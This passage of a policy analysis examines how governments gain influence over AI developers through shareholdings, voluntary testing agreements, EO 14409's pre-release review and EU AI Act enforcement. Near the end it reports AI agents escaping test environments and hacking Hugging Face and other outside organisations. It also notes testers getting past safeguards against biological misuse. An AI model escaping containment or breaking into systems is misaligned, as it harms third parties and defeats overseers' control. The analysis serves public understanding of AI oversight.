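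A veto also draws its holder into the company's disputes. In September 2026, U.S. Steel was negotiating a new contract with the United Steelworkers union. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that the national security agreement complicated labour relations at both U.S. Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, thinks the share put Trump in a difficult position. A president with a veto over model releases would be in a similar position, since people could blame him for any model he allowed or blocked.

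Britain has the longest experience with golden shares. The Thatcher government introduced them in the 1980s to keep a veto over some decisions at companies it was privatizing. The European Court of Justice struck down several countries' golden shares in the early 2000s as unjustified restrictions on the movement of capital, and Britain had to give up its share in the airport operator BAA in 2003. It still holds golden shares in defence companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. Governments have mostly had to defend these vetoes on security grounds, and would presumably defend one over an AI lab the same way.

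### General Motors, Chrysler and AIG

The US government's largest shareholdings of recent decades came out of the 2008 financial crisis. It took 79.9% of AIG in connection with an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve. After General Motors (GM) and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, the Treasury owned about 61% of the new GM and about 10% of the new Chrysler.

Some of the government's biggest interventions in the carmakers came before the Treasury owned any of their common stock. In March 2009, when GM depended on federal loans, the Obama administration made its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. It also told Chrysler that it would get more money only if it reached an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat within a month. The administration didn't need shareholder votes to make these demands because it could let either company collapse by refusing to lend more.

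The Treasury also attached conditions to Fiat's shares in Chrysler. Fiat started with 20% and could earn another 15% in three steps, one of which required a 40-mile-per-gallon car that Chrysler would build in the United States. Fiat had completed all three by January 2012. The government therefore influenced a product decision through Fiat's stake rather than its own.

The government's power over executive pay at rescued companies did not depend on how much of each company it owned. In October 2009 Kenneth Feinberg, a Treasury official, cut the cash salaries of the best-paid employees at seven rescued companies by roughly 90% on average. He had the same authority over Bank of America, where the government held preferred stock without ordinary voting rights, as he had over AIG, GM and Chrysler, where it owned about 80%, 61% and 10% respectively. His authority came from the rescue law and the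 terms of the aid.

Without that power, the government's 80% stake in AIG had given it surprisingly little influence. In March 2009, AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to the division whose trades had nearly destroyed the company. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had objected, but AIG's chief executive, whom the government had installed six months earlier, replied that the contracts were binding. Many recipients agreed to return their bonuses after New York's attorney general demanded their names and the House of Representatives voted to tax the payments at 90%.

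Politicians who controlled no shares could also influence company decisions. In June 2009, Congressman Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the bailouts, called GM's chief executive about a parts warehouse the company planned to close in his Massachusetts district. GM postponed the closure by more than a year.

### China's 1% stakes

Chinese officials have attached strong rights to very small holdings. State-backed investors hold "special management shares" in internet companies, which give them authority over key decisions without full state ownership. Hult names the microblogging service Weibo and the livestreaming company Kuaishou as examples, and cites reports of similar stakes in units of Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's parent, ByteDance.

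Chinese government stakes are often about 1% of a company's main Chinese subsidiary. In 2020 a state-backed fund paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1% of a Weibo subsidiary. The stake gave it the right to appoint a director and veto certain content decisions. In 2021 another state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and one of the three seats on its board. An ordinary investor would not get these rights with a 1% stake, and the state could presumably have obtained them with a smaller one.

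The effect of the shares is harder to identify because Chinese regulators could already give these companies orders. In April 2018, three years before the government took its stake in ByteDance, regulators told ByteDance to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes. The company closed it, and its founder apologized publicly and promised to hire thousands more content reviewers. The shares probably help officials learn about decisions earlier and take part in routine ones, but they can't have added much to the government's power to compel these companies.

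### Where the percentage did matter

The Renault case suggests that a government can also gain influence through the votes attached to its shares, not only through vetoes, conditions and outside powers. A French law of 2014 gave long-term shareholders double votes unless two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting went against it. The state had owned Renault stock for decades, so it stood to gain double votes. Renault's board asked shareholders to keep one vote per share. According to R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, the French economy minister then spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's holding from 15% to almost 20% and blocked the board's proposal. The proposal received about 60% of the votes, less than the two-thirds it needed.

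France won that dispute with ordinary votes it had bought in the market. The law also mattered, because the board would have won if it had needed only a simple majority. The dispute was over how many votes shareholders should have, which has to be decided at a shareholders' meeting, unlike the release of a car or an AI model.

GM is the other exception, since a majority stake gave the Treasury power over the board. The Treasury recruited Edward Whitacre, a retired telecoms executive, as chairman of the new company, and within five months the board had replaced the chief executive. A 5% shareholder couldn't have done that without special rights. But the Obama administration had promised not to run GM, and it mostly kept that promise. When the board cancelled the sale of Opel, GM's European business, in November 2009, US officials said they had left the decision to the company, although the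 German government had spent months arranging the sale.

R Street's account of Airbus is weaker evidence that ownership matters. After production of the A380 airliner went badly wrong in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's plants would lose jobs. France owned about 15% of the parent company. The German chancellor took part even though the German government had relied on the carmaker Daimler to hold the German side's shares.

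There is little systematic evidence on the effects of government shareholdings. According to R Street, OECD research links poor performance and political interference to the degree of government ownership. This is evidence that the size of a stake matters, but it comes mostly from enterprises that governments control, so it tells us little about a 5% holding. Poor performance may also lead to state ownership, since governments rescue failing companies. Palladino, who favours government stakes, says in *Public Equity Stakes in U.S. Economic Policymaking* that there isn't enough research on whether and how they can work as a deliberate policy outside a crisis.

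### Does owning a company make a government a weaker regulator?

A shareholding can also change how the government behaves. Strict review can lower a company's value, so a government that owns part of an AI lab has a reason to review its models less strictly. Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush expected a government stake to make release delays less likely. R Street argues that the normal checks on political interference stop working when a government is both regulator and shareholder.

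A higher share price benefits owners of ordinary stock, but it doesn't benefit the government as holder of the U.S. Steel golden share, which it can't sell and which pays nothing. Even with ordinary stock, the sums are small for a government. If it owned 5% of OpenAI at the November valuation, a 10% fall in the company's value would cost it $6.25 billion, less than a thousandth of a year's federal spending. The government also takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it already has a financial interest in any lab that makes money. But a president can boast about a rising share price more easily than about future tax receipts. The Intel stake has gained roughly $32 billion on paper, and some people in the White House probably care about keeping that gain.

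Strict review usually lowers a company's value in the short run, because customers who can't buy its new model may go to a rival. An owner with equal stakes in every lab would mind this less, since the sales one lab lost would go to another. A long-term owner might even want strict review, because a disaster could cost far more than a month's delay. But politicians rarely act like long-term owners, because a delay loses money immediately, while a disaster may never happen or may happen after they leave office.

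The last step in the argument is that an interest in the share price would affect the reviewers, which could easily happen at present. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI and the export-control bureau, holds the Intel shares, and Trump gave one of its under secretaries the U.S. Steel vetoes. If the department also held a stake in OpenAI, one cabinet secretary would be responsible for the investment, the testers and the export controls. CAISI's staff might still report honestly on a dangerous model, but the secretary would have a reason to prefer a mild report.

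Germany's treatment of Deutsche Telekom suggests that a government may protect a company it partly owns from competition. The government kept a large stake after it privatized the company in 1996, and R Street says the company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network from competition. In 2007, when the state and its development bank still owned about a third of the company, Germany passed a law that shielded Deutsche Telekom's new high-speed network from having to open to rivals. The European Court of Justice ruled against the law in 2009. The government said it wanted to encourage investment, and that may have been its real reason, so the case doesn't prove that ownership was the cause.

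A government can have the same conflict without owning shares. Paoli notes that in 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. The government restricts those sales for national security reasons, but it makes more money under the agreement when it permits more of them.

R Street also fears that officials would use a stake to control what AI models say and when companies deploy them. This is nearly the opposite of weak review, but both could happen at the same lab. An administration might approve a model that is good at hacking with little scrutiny, then pressure the company over how the model describes the president.

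### Keeping the owner away from the testers

Making the shareholding passive solves only part of the problem. A government that can't vote has less opportunity to meddle through its shares, but it still profits when the price rises. The Commerce Department's stake in Intel is passive in this sense, but the department still has billions of dollars that depend on Intel's success.

An independently run fund would do more, if the law stopped officials from instructing its managers and kept the managers away from the testers. Tierney contrasts the American collection of stakes with Norway's and Singapore's funds, which he says are authorized by legislatures, transparent and subject to oversight. Norway's fund also spreads its money across thousands of companies, so a delay at one of them barely affects it. The common fund in the OpenAI proposal would hold stock in AI developers, so tighter safety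 rules across the industry could hurt all its investments at once.

The United States has separated ownership from regulation before. In January 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the government's AIG stake into a trust with three independent trustees. The New York Fed was AIG's lender and also supervised banks, and it didn't want to run the company as well. R Street cites the OECD's guidelines in its case against government stakes, but those guidelines explain how governments should own companies and recommend clearly separating ownership from market regulation.

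For AI labs, the government could keep the shares out of the Commerce Department and require CAISI to publish its main findings, with dangerous details removed. Outsiders could then see whether officials had ignored a warning. The president would still oversee both the testers and the department holding the shares, so these measures would reduce the conflict of interest but not end it.

Supporters of public ownership also argue that citizens deserve a share of the gains, especially when public money helps to produce them. Palladino warns that industrial policy can otherwise leave the public with the losses and private investors with the profits. That may justify tolerating a conflict of interest, but it doesn't reduce the conflict. A tax could collect some of the same money without putting any official in charge of a share portfolio.

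Palladino's main argument is that the government has little say once a company has received a grant or loan, but as a shareholder it can stay "involved in the key choice points" while the company invests and develops new products. She wants the government to vote on major decisions, sometimes hold board seats, and manage its stakes through a dedicated public institution. We can't judge from the Intel deal whether this works, because the government gave up nearly all the rights that her argument depends on.

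Palladino also insists that the public's interests differ from those of private shareholders. The managers of a public fund would have much less reason to want lenient testing if they had a legal duty to put safety ahead of the share price. But 5% of the ordinary votes wouldn't give them enough power to act on that duty. A golden share, which is among Palladino's options, would work better if it carried a veto over releases, because its holder could stop a dangerous model and would earn nothing by letting it through.

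## What do governments get from voluntary testing agreements?

Voluntary agreements let the US government run AI models that their makers haven't released yet, sometimes with the safety features switched off. Even a large shareholder can't normally demand that kind of access. But no published term lets the government delay a model's release, and officials have kept most of the terms secret.

### The CAISI agreements

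CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two agreements in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The Trump administration renamed the institute but kept the agreements, and later renegotiated them to fit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. NIST says the new versions reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the White House's 2025 strategy for AI.

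The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers with testing agreements to five. Meta was not among them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the expansion a "sharp change" for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

NIST's announcement describes the terms only in general language:

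- CAISI can test models before and after release, and can do research with the developers.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.
- Testing can take place in classified settings.
- Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and a group of national-security experts from several agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce, regularly gives feedback.

Classified testing is probably the hardest of these for anyone else to copy. To check whether a model gives correct advice about a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know the correct answer, which is secret, so a private evaluator or a company's own safety team usually can't run that test.

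CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. That total seems to include tests from both before and after models were released, and NIST doesn't say how many came before. This matters because CAISI can test some released models without the developer's agreement. In September 2025, for example, it published a report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

NIST hasn't published the agreements themselves, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer must submit every major model or can choose which ones, how long testers get, whether the developer must respond to the findings, or how either side can end the arrangement. The word "frequently" suggests that developers have some choice about removing safeguards. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for telling the public about the tests.

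CAISI used to tell the public more. In late 2024, it and UK AISI published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports came out after the models did, and in them the two organisations warned that their testers had worked with limited time and resources. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre has since stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

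There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help people who want to do it, and developers will share more with testers who keep quiet. But CAISI could publish its main conclusions without the dangerous details, as it did in 2024.

CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year according to the Associated Press, or $2 million for each of the five developers. One director lost the job within days of getting it in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director.

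### Section 3 of EO 14409, clause by clause

EO 14409 set up a second way for the government to access some of the same models. Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it. They must consult the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, but the order doesn't put Commerce in charge.

Clause (a) tells the agencies to build a classified benchmark to test models for "advanced cyber capabilities", and to decide how well a model must score to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official both sets the standard and applies it. The clause covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was bad at breaking into computers. The CAISI agreements cover national-security risks more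 generally.

Under the voluntary framework described in clause (b), developers could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.

Second, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model three days beforehand would comply. The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The CAISI agreements also provide access after a model's release, which the order doesn't mention.

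Third, developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The order doesn't define trusted partners, but it says their early access should strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier section tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If a new model is good at finding security flaws in software, a bank that gets it a month before criminals do has that month to fix flaws in its own systems.

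Clause (c) disclaims any licensing or preclearance power. Officials can't cite section 3 as authority for a veto, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The government used one of those powers in the same month, when it put export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If an agency kept a model for 60 days or let it leak, the developer couldn't sue under the order. It would have to rely on a signed agreement or another law, such as the one that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets.

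### 30 days before what?

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to other trusted partners, which normally happens before public release. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, including those by CBS News, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and Axios, in *Scoop* (2026).

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. Under the correct reading of the order, the government could have the model from 30 January. Under the common reading, it would get the model on 2 March, after the banks. The earlier date gives officials two months before the public release instead of one, and lets them influence which outsiders get the model first. If a developer had no trusted partners and went straight to the public, the order is unclear about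 when the 30 days would end, but presumably they would end on the public release date.

In practice, the review may have moved closer to what the news reports describe. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies in August to share models as close to public release as possible. This helps testers examine what customers will get, because a model can change a good deal late in training. But it leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

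An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. CBS News reports that Trump cancelled the signing in May because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, which would have kept the draft far short of a licensing system.

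Cutting the review window from 90 days to 30 probably hurt government testers more than it helped developers. Developers run their own safety tests in the last weeks before a release, and government testers can work at the same time, so a 30-day review might cause no delay. A 90-day review would have caused some delay, because developers often don't have a nearly finished model three months before release. But with 90 days, testers could have tried multi-step attacks, learned from the failures and tried again. They could have done much of that in 60 days.

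### The framework that the White House won't publish

The White House says it finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many people expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the administration didn't have to share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

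On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies, which Forlini says included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about these meetings and spoke to Axios. They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed model (one whose maker keeps its inner workings private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risks". Officials from across the administration will review the models, which will sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

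Employees would also face limits on using a model during the 30 days, but Axios doesn't specify whose employees. They seem more likely to be government staff than the developer's, since the order calls for protection against insider threats when the government has access. In that case, the rule would protect the developer from leaks. If they are the developer's own staff, the developer would be conceding much more, because the rule would restrict how it uses its own model internally, which no other part of the order does.

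The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. The exclusion suits companies such as Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open models and met Trump and Lutnick in the week before the briefing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because testing before release is more valuable for open models. A company can restrict a closed model after finding a problem, but it can't recall an open one that people have already downloaded. The best argument for the exclusion is probably that open models have tended to be less capable than the best closed ones. That would justify a high capability threshold for testing open models, but not an exemption for those that exceed it.

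Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even that one has taken place, according to CBS News. In September, with the framework still unpublished, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release it, Semafor reports. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already requested the complete text in August under the Freedom of Information Act (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2026). The group sued on 1 September. It also wants the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

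The two sides reached an agreement over the lawsuit later that month. But in early November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is no official list of participants. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part, but a company can attend a briefing without submitting a model. The clearest case is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Google said in July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, but that was before the framework was finished.

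### What Britain gets, and what it publishes

UK AISI has similar access and a much larger budget. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million a year. The British institute began in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park and leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The promise wasn't binding, and news reports the following spring suggested that several companies still hadn't let the institute test a model before release.

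By the end of 2024 the institute was testing unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, as its joint reports with its US counterpart showed. Britain signed memoranda with the two companies in 2025 and published them, whereas the US government did not publish its own agreements. The memoranda aren't legally binding, and they deal more with investment and public services than with testing. Neither gives the institute a right to a particular model by a particular date.

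The institute publishes much of what it learns, but often in a form that protects the developers. Its May 2024 report on five models identified them only by colours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined results from more than 30 models and mostly left out their names. Testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took them about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Readers can tell that safeguards were improving at one or more companies, but not which ones.

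The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it built for running its tests, so other evaluators can use the same methods.

EO 14409 may make British access to new models depend on American access. Axios reports that it's unclear whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners. If UK AISI can qualify, it could get a covered model as soon as the American review ends, provided US officials and the developer both choose it. If it can't, it may have to wait longer. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over, which is consistent with either possibility.

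### Auditors instead of government testers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives access to people the companies choose. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document has four layers:

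- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and that prevent hacking or unintended access to technical systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

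The Accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. In early November, the Associated Press reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

The companies have since accepted some dates. On 3 December 2026, they agreed that by the end of the month they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they would put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The White House announced these dates without mentioning any penalty for missing them.

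Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires listed companies to be audited, and a federal board inspects the auditors and can bar them from the work. The Accord has no equivalent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and outside evaluators, along with possible conflicts of interest. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to soften its criticism. The Associated Press notes that developers can also limit what evaluators see, or stop using them.

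The Accord covers some things that government testing misses. Its controls are supposed to work during training, months before CAISI or the NSA might see a model, and they target the risk that a model breaks into other systems without being asked. An auditor with good access could find out that a company's monitoring doesn't work, which a government tester probably couldn't learn from a copy of the finished model.

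But the auditor reports to the company, so the government learns the findings only if the company or the auditor passes them on. This makes government shareholding more useful than it was before. A government with its own director on the board committee would receive the auditor's reports, while the Accord would give CAISI no right to them. The company would still have to appoint the director to that committee, and the Accord's requirement that the committee be independent might rule out a government official.

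In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whom Trump chose to coordinate federal AI policy, separately told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Accord doesn't require companies to report incidents to the government, so a developer could refuse without breaking it, even though the warning sounds like an order.

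### The 30-day case

Suppose the developer whose new model may be able to break into well-defended networks has an agreement with CAISI. On the first day, it sends CAISI a version without safeguards. CAISI tests the model in a classified setting, perhaps against copies of real government networks, and brings in experts from other agencies. By the third week, officials might have a good idea of whether the model can break into such networks. A government with 5% of the shares might still be waiting for a court hearing on its request to see the company's records.

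The results would still be uncertain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from test results beyond the setting of the test. A model that fails to break into a copy of a network in three weeks may succeed against the real one once thousands of customers are trying different approaches. Success in the test is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model is at least capable of breaking in.

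If CAISI does find that the model can break in, it tells the developer, which then decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, let only some customers use the model, or delay it. As far as the published terms go, the developer could also release the model on schedule, but that would be risky. If criminals then used the model to attack a hospital, the company would have to explain to a court and to Congress why it had ignored a government warning. The warning could therefore change the release even though the developer is not required to act on it.

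Voluntary testing depends on the company sending the government its model. Because the company believes in its safeguards, it might decide in good faith that government testing can wait until after the release.

EO 14409 would give the government more say over who gets the model first. Suppose the developer plans to give 40 banks and power companies access from day 15 and everyone else from day 30. The government then has at most 15 days alone with the model unless the developer postpones the partners' access, and the NSA may need some of those days to decide whether the model is covered. If the NSA decides it is, officials can ask the developer to add certain water utilities to the 40 and drop a bank with poor security. They can also suggest limiting the model to trusted partners for another month. The developer can say no to each of these, but it has agreed to choose the partners jointly,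 so it can't easily claim that the government should have no say in the list.

If the NSA finds that the model is below the threshold, the review under the order ends, though CAISI could continue testing under its own agreement. Neither route lets the testers stop the release. An official who wanted to stop it would have to find another legal power or ask the company's chief executive to do so.

### What the companies gain

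A developer that agrees to testing has security experts attack its model for free. Some of these experts know from classified work how foreign governments hack, which the company can't learn elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service suggests that joining the EO 14409 framework may bring closer cooperation on security with defence and civilian agencies. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI, which suggests that it values government testing or wants to appear to.

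Testing may also help labs sell their models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. In May, according to Axios, the White House's cyber office was developing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. A lab whose models the government had already examined would have an advantage if the government made testing a condition of buying them. Choosing trusted partners could also help sales, because a bank that relies on a model for its security will probably still be paying for it months later.

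The companies inside the process also know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favours the big firms that have seen the framework, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller labs have complained about this. The three labs that commented on the draft could presumably ask for terms that suited them. A start-up can't prepare for a review whose conditions it has never seen, and Semafor reports that people in the industry worry firms outside the briefings won't opt in for that reason. The advantage is fairly small for now, since a firm that stays out of a voluntary review can still release its model. It would be large if customers or officials began to treat the review as a requirement.

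Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. That overstates the order itself, which disclaims any such power, but it fits the wider situation better. After the export controls on Anthropic in June, a developer could reasonably think that cooperating with testers was the easiest way to avoid the same treatment. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this fear explains their cooperation. Some of the cooperation surely predates the fear, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements almost two years before the export controls.

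Companies also take risks by agreeing. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models, and warns that government systems holding sensitive details about models would attract hackers. A developer can't be sure what officials will do with a bad result. It might volunteer a model to get help with its safeguards, only to give another part of the government evidence for restricting the model. This risk gives the government some influence over companies that cooperate, but it may also lead a nervous company to submit its model late or with the safeguards still on.

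## What access can governments require by law?

Under European Union law, officials can demand access to a model and fine a company that withholds it, so developers have less choice than under a voluntary agreement. American states can demand reports from developers but not access to their models, and no federal law requires developers to submit models for government testing before release.

### The EU's powers, article by article

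The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which probably covers every recent frontier model. Companies must test these models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. But the European Commission couldn't investigate or fine companies until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

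The mildest power is a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that the act already requires a company to keep, and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a violation first. The request must include a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 lets officials test the model itself. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. The office can then test a model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 wasn't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the act's Scientific Panel. The panel has up to 60 independent experts, who can issue an alert by simple majority,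 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The systemic-risk ground seems to let the office test a model without sending questions first, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence.

The access can go far beyond what customers get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to demand:

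- the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its source code
- the computers that host the model
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees

The company can't impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the test. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the testers did. CAISI's agreements, by comparison, apparently leave developers some choice about removing safeguards.

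According to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a company to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably still expect strong evidence. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

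A company that refuses any of these demands or breaks its duties under the act risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. These articles don't let officials search a company's offices or seize a model, so the Commission depends on companies preferring to comply rather than pay a fine.

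The procedural rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. This emergency power is a limited approval right, because the Commission must also make a prima facie finding, based on an initial look at the evidence, that the company broke the act. The Commission adopted these rules under two provisions of the act that let it settle the details of evaluations and fines, and a company might argue in court that neither allows an interim ban. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict models.

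### What the Commission has used

So far the Commission has only requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

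Under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information requested. The requests may sound optional because they were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq explains that companies can decline a "simple" request when it concerns certain AI systems instead.

The Commission then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many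 incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon why a second round of questions was necessary. The companies had reported incidents, she said, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is a basic weakness of any legal right to information, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, however large the fine. Testing a model and inspecting the systems around it might reveal problems that the company missed.

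The Commission may not be ready to do that at scale. In September it was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing use and test results, because the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves.

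Officials have made stronger threats. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic before the end of the year, though the decision could slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

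It is too early to tell whether the EU's questions have changed anything. Even if the companies' answers describe new safeguards, the questions may not have prompted them, because a developer whose agents have just hacked another company already has good reasons to add safeguards.

### Does the act cover a model that is still in testing?

The planned cases could fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin cites lawyers who say the act therefore does not cover the incidents.

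Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a compromise reading from a Commission official. Under this reading, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 gives this view some support because it tells companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would make little sense if the rules ignored everything that happens during development. But the exemption is explicit, and the Commission's reading has the awkward result that the rules would start to apply only after something had gone wrong.

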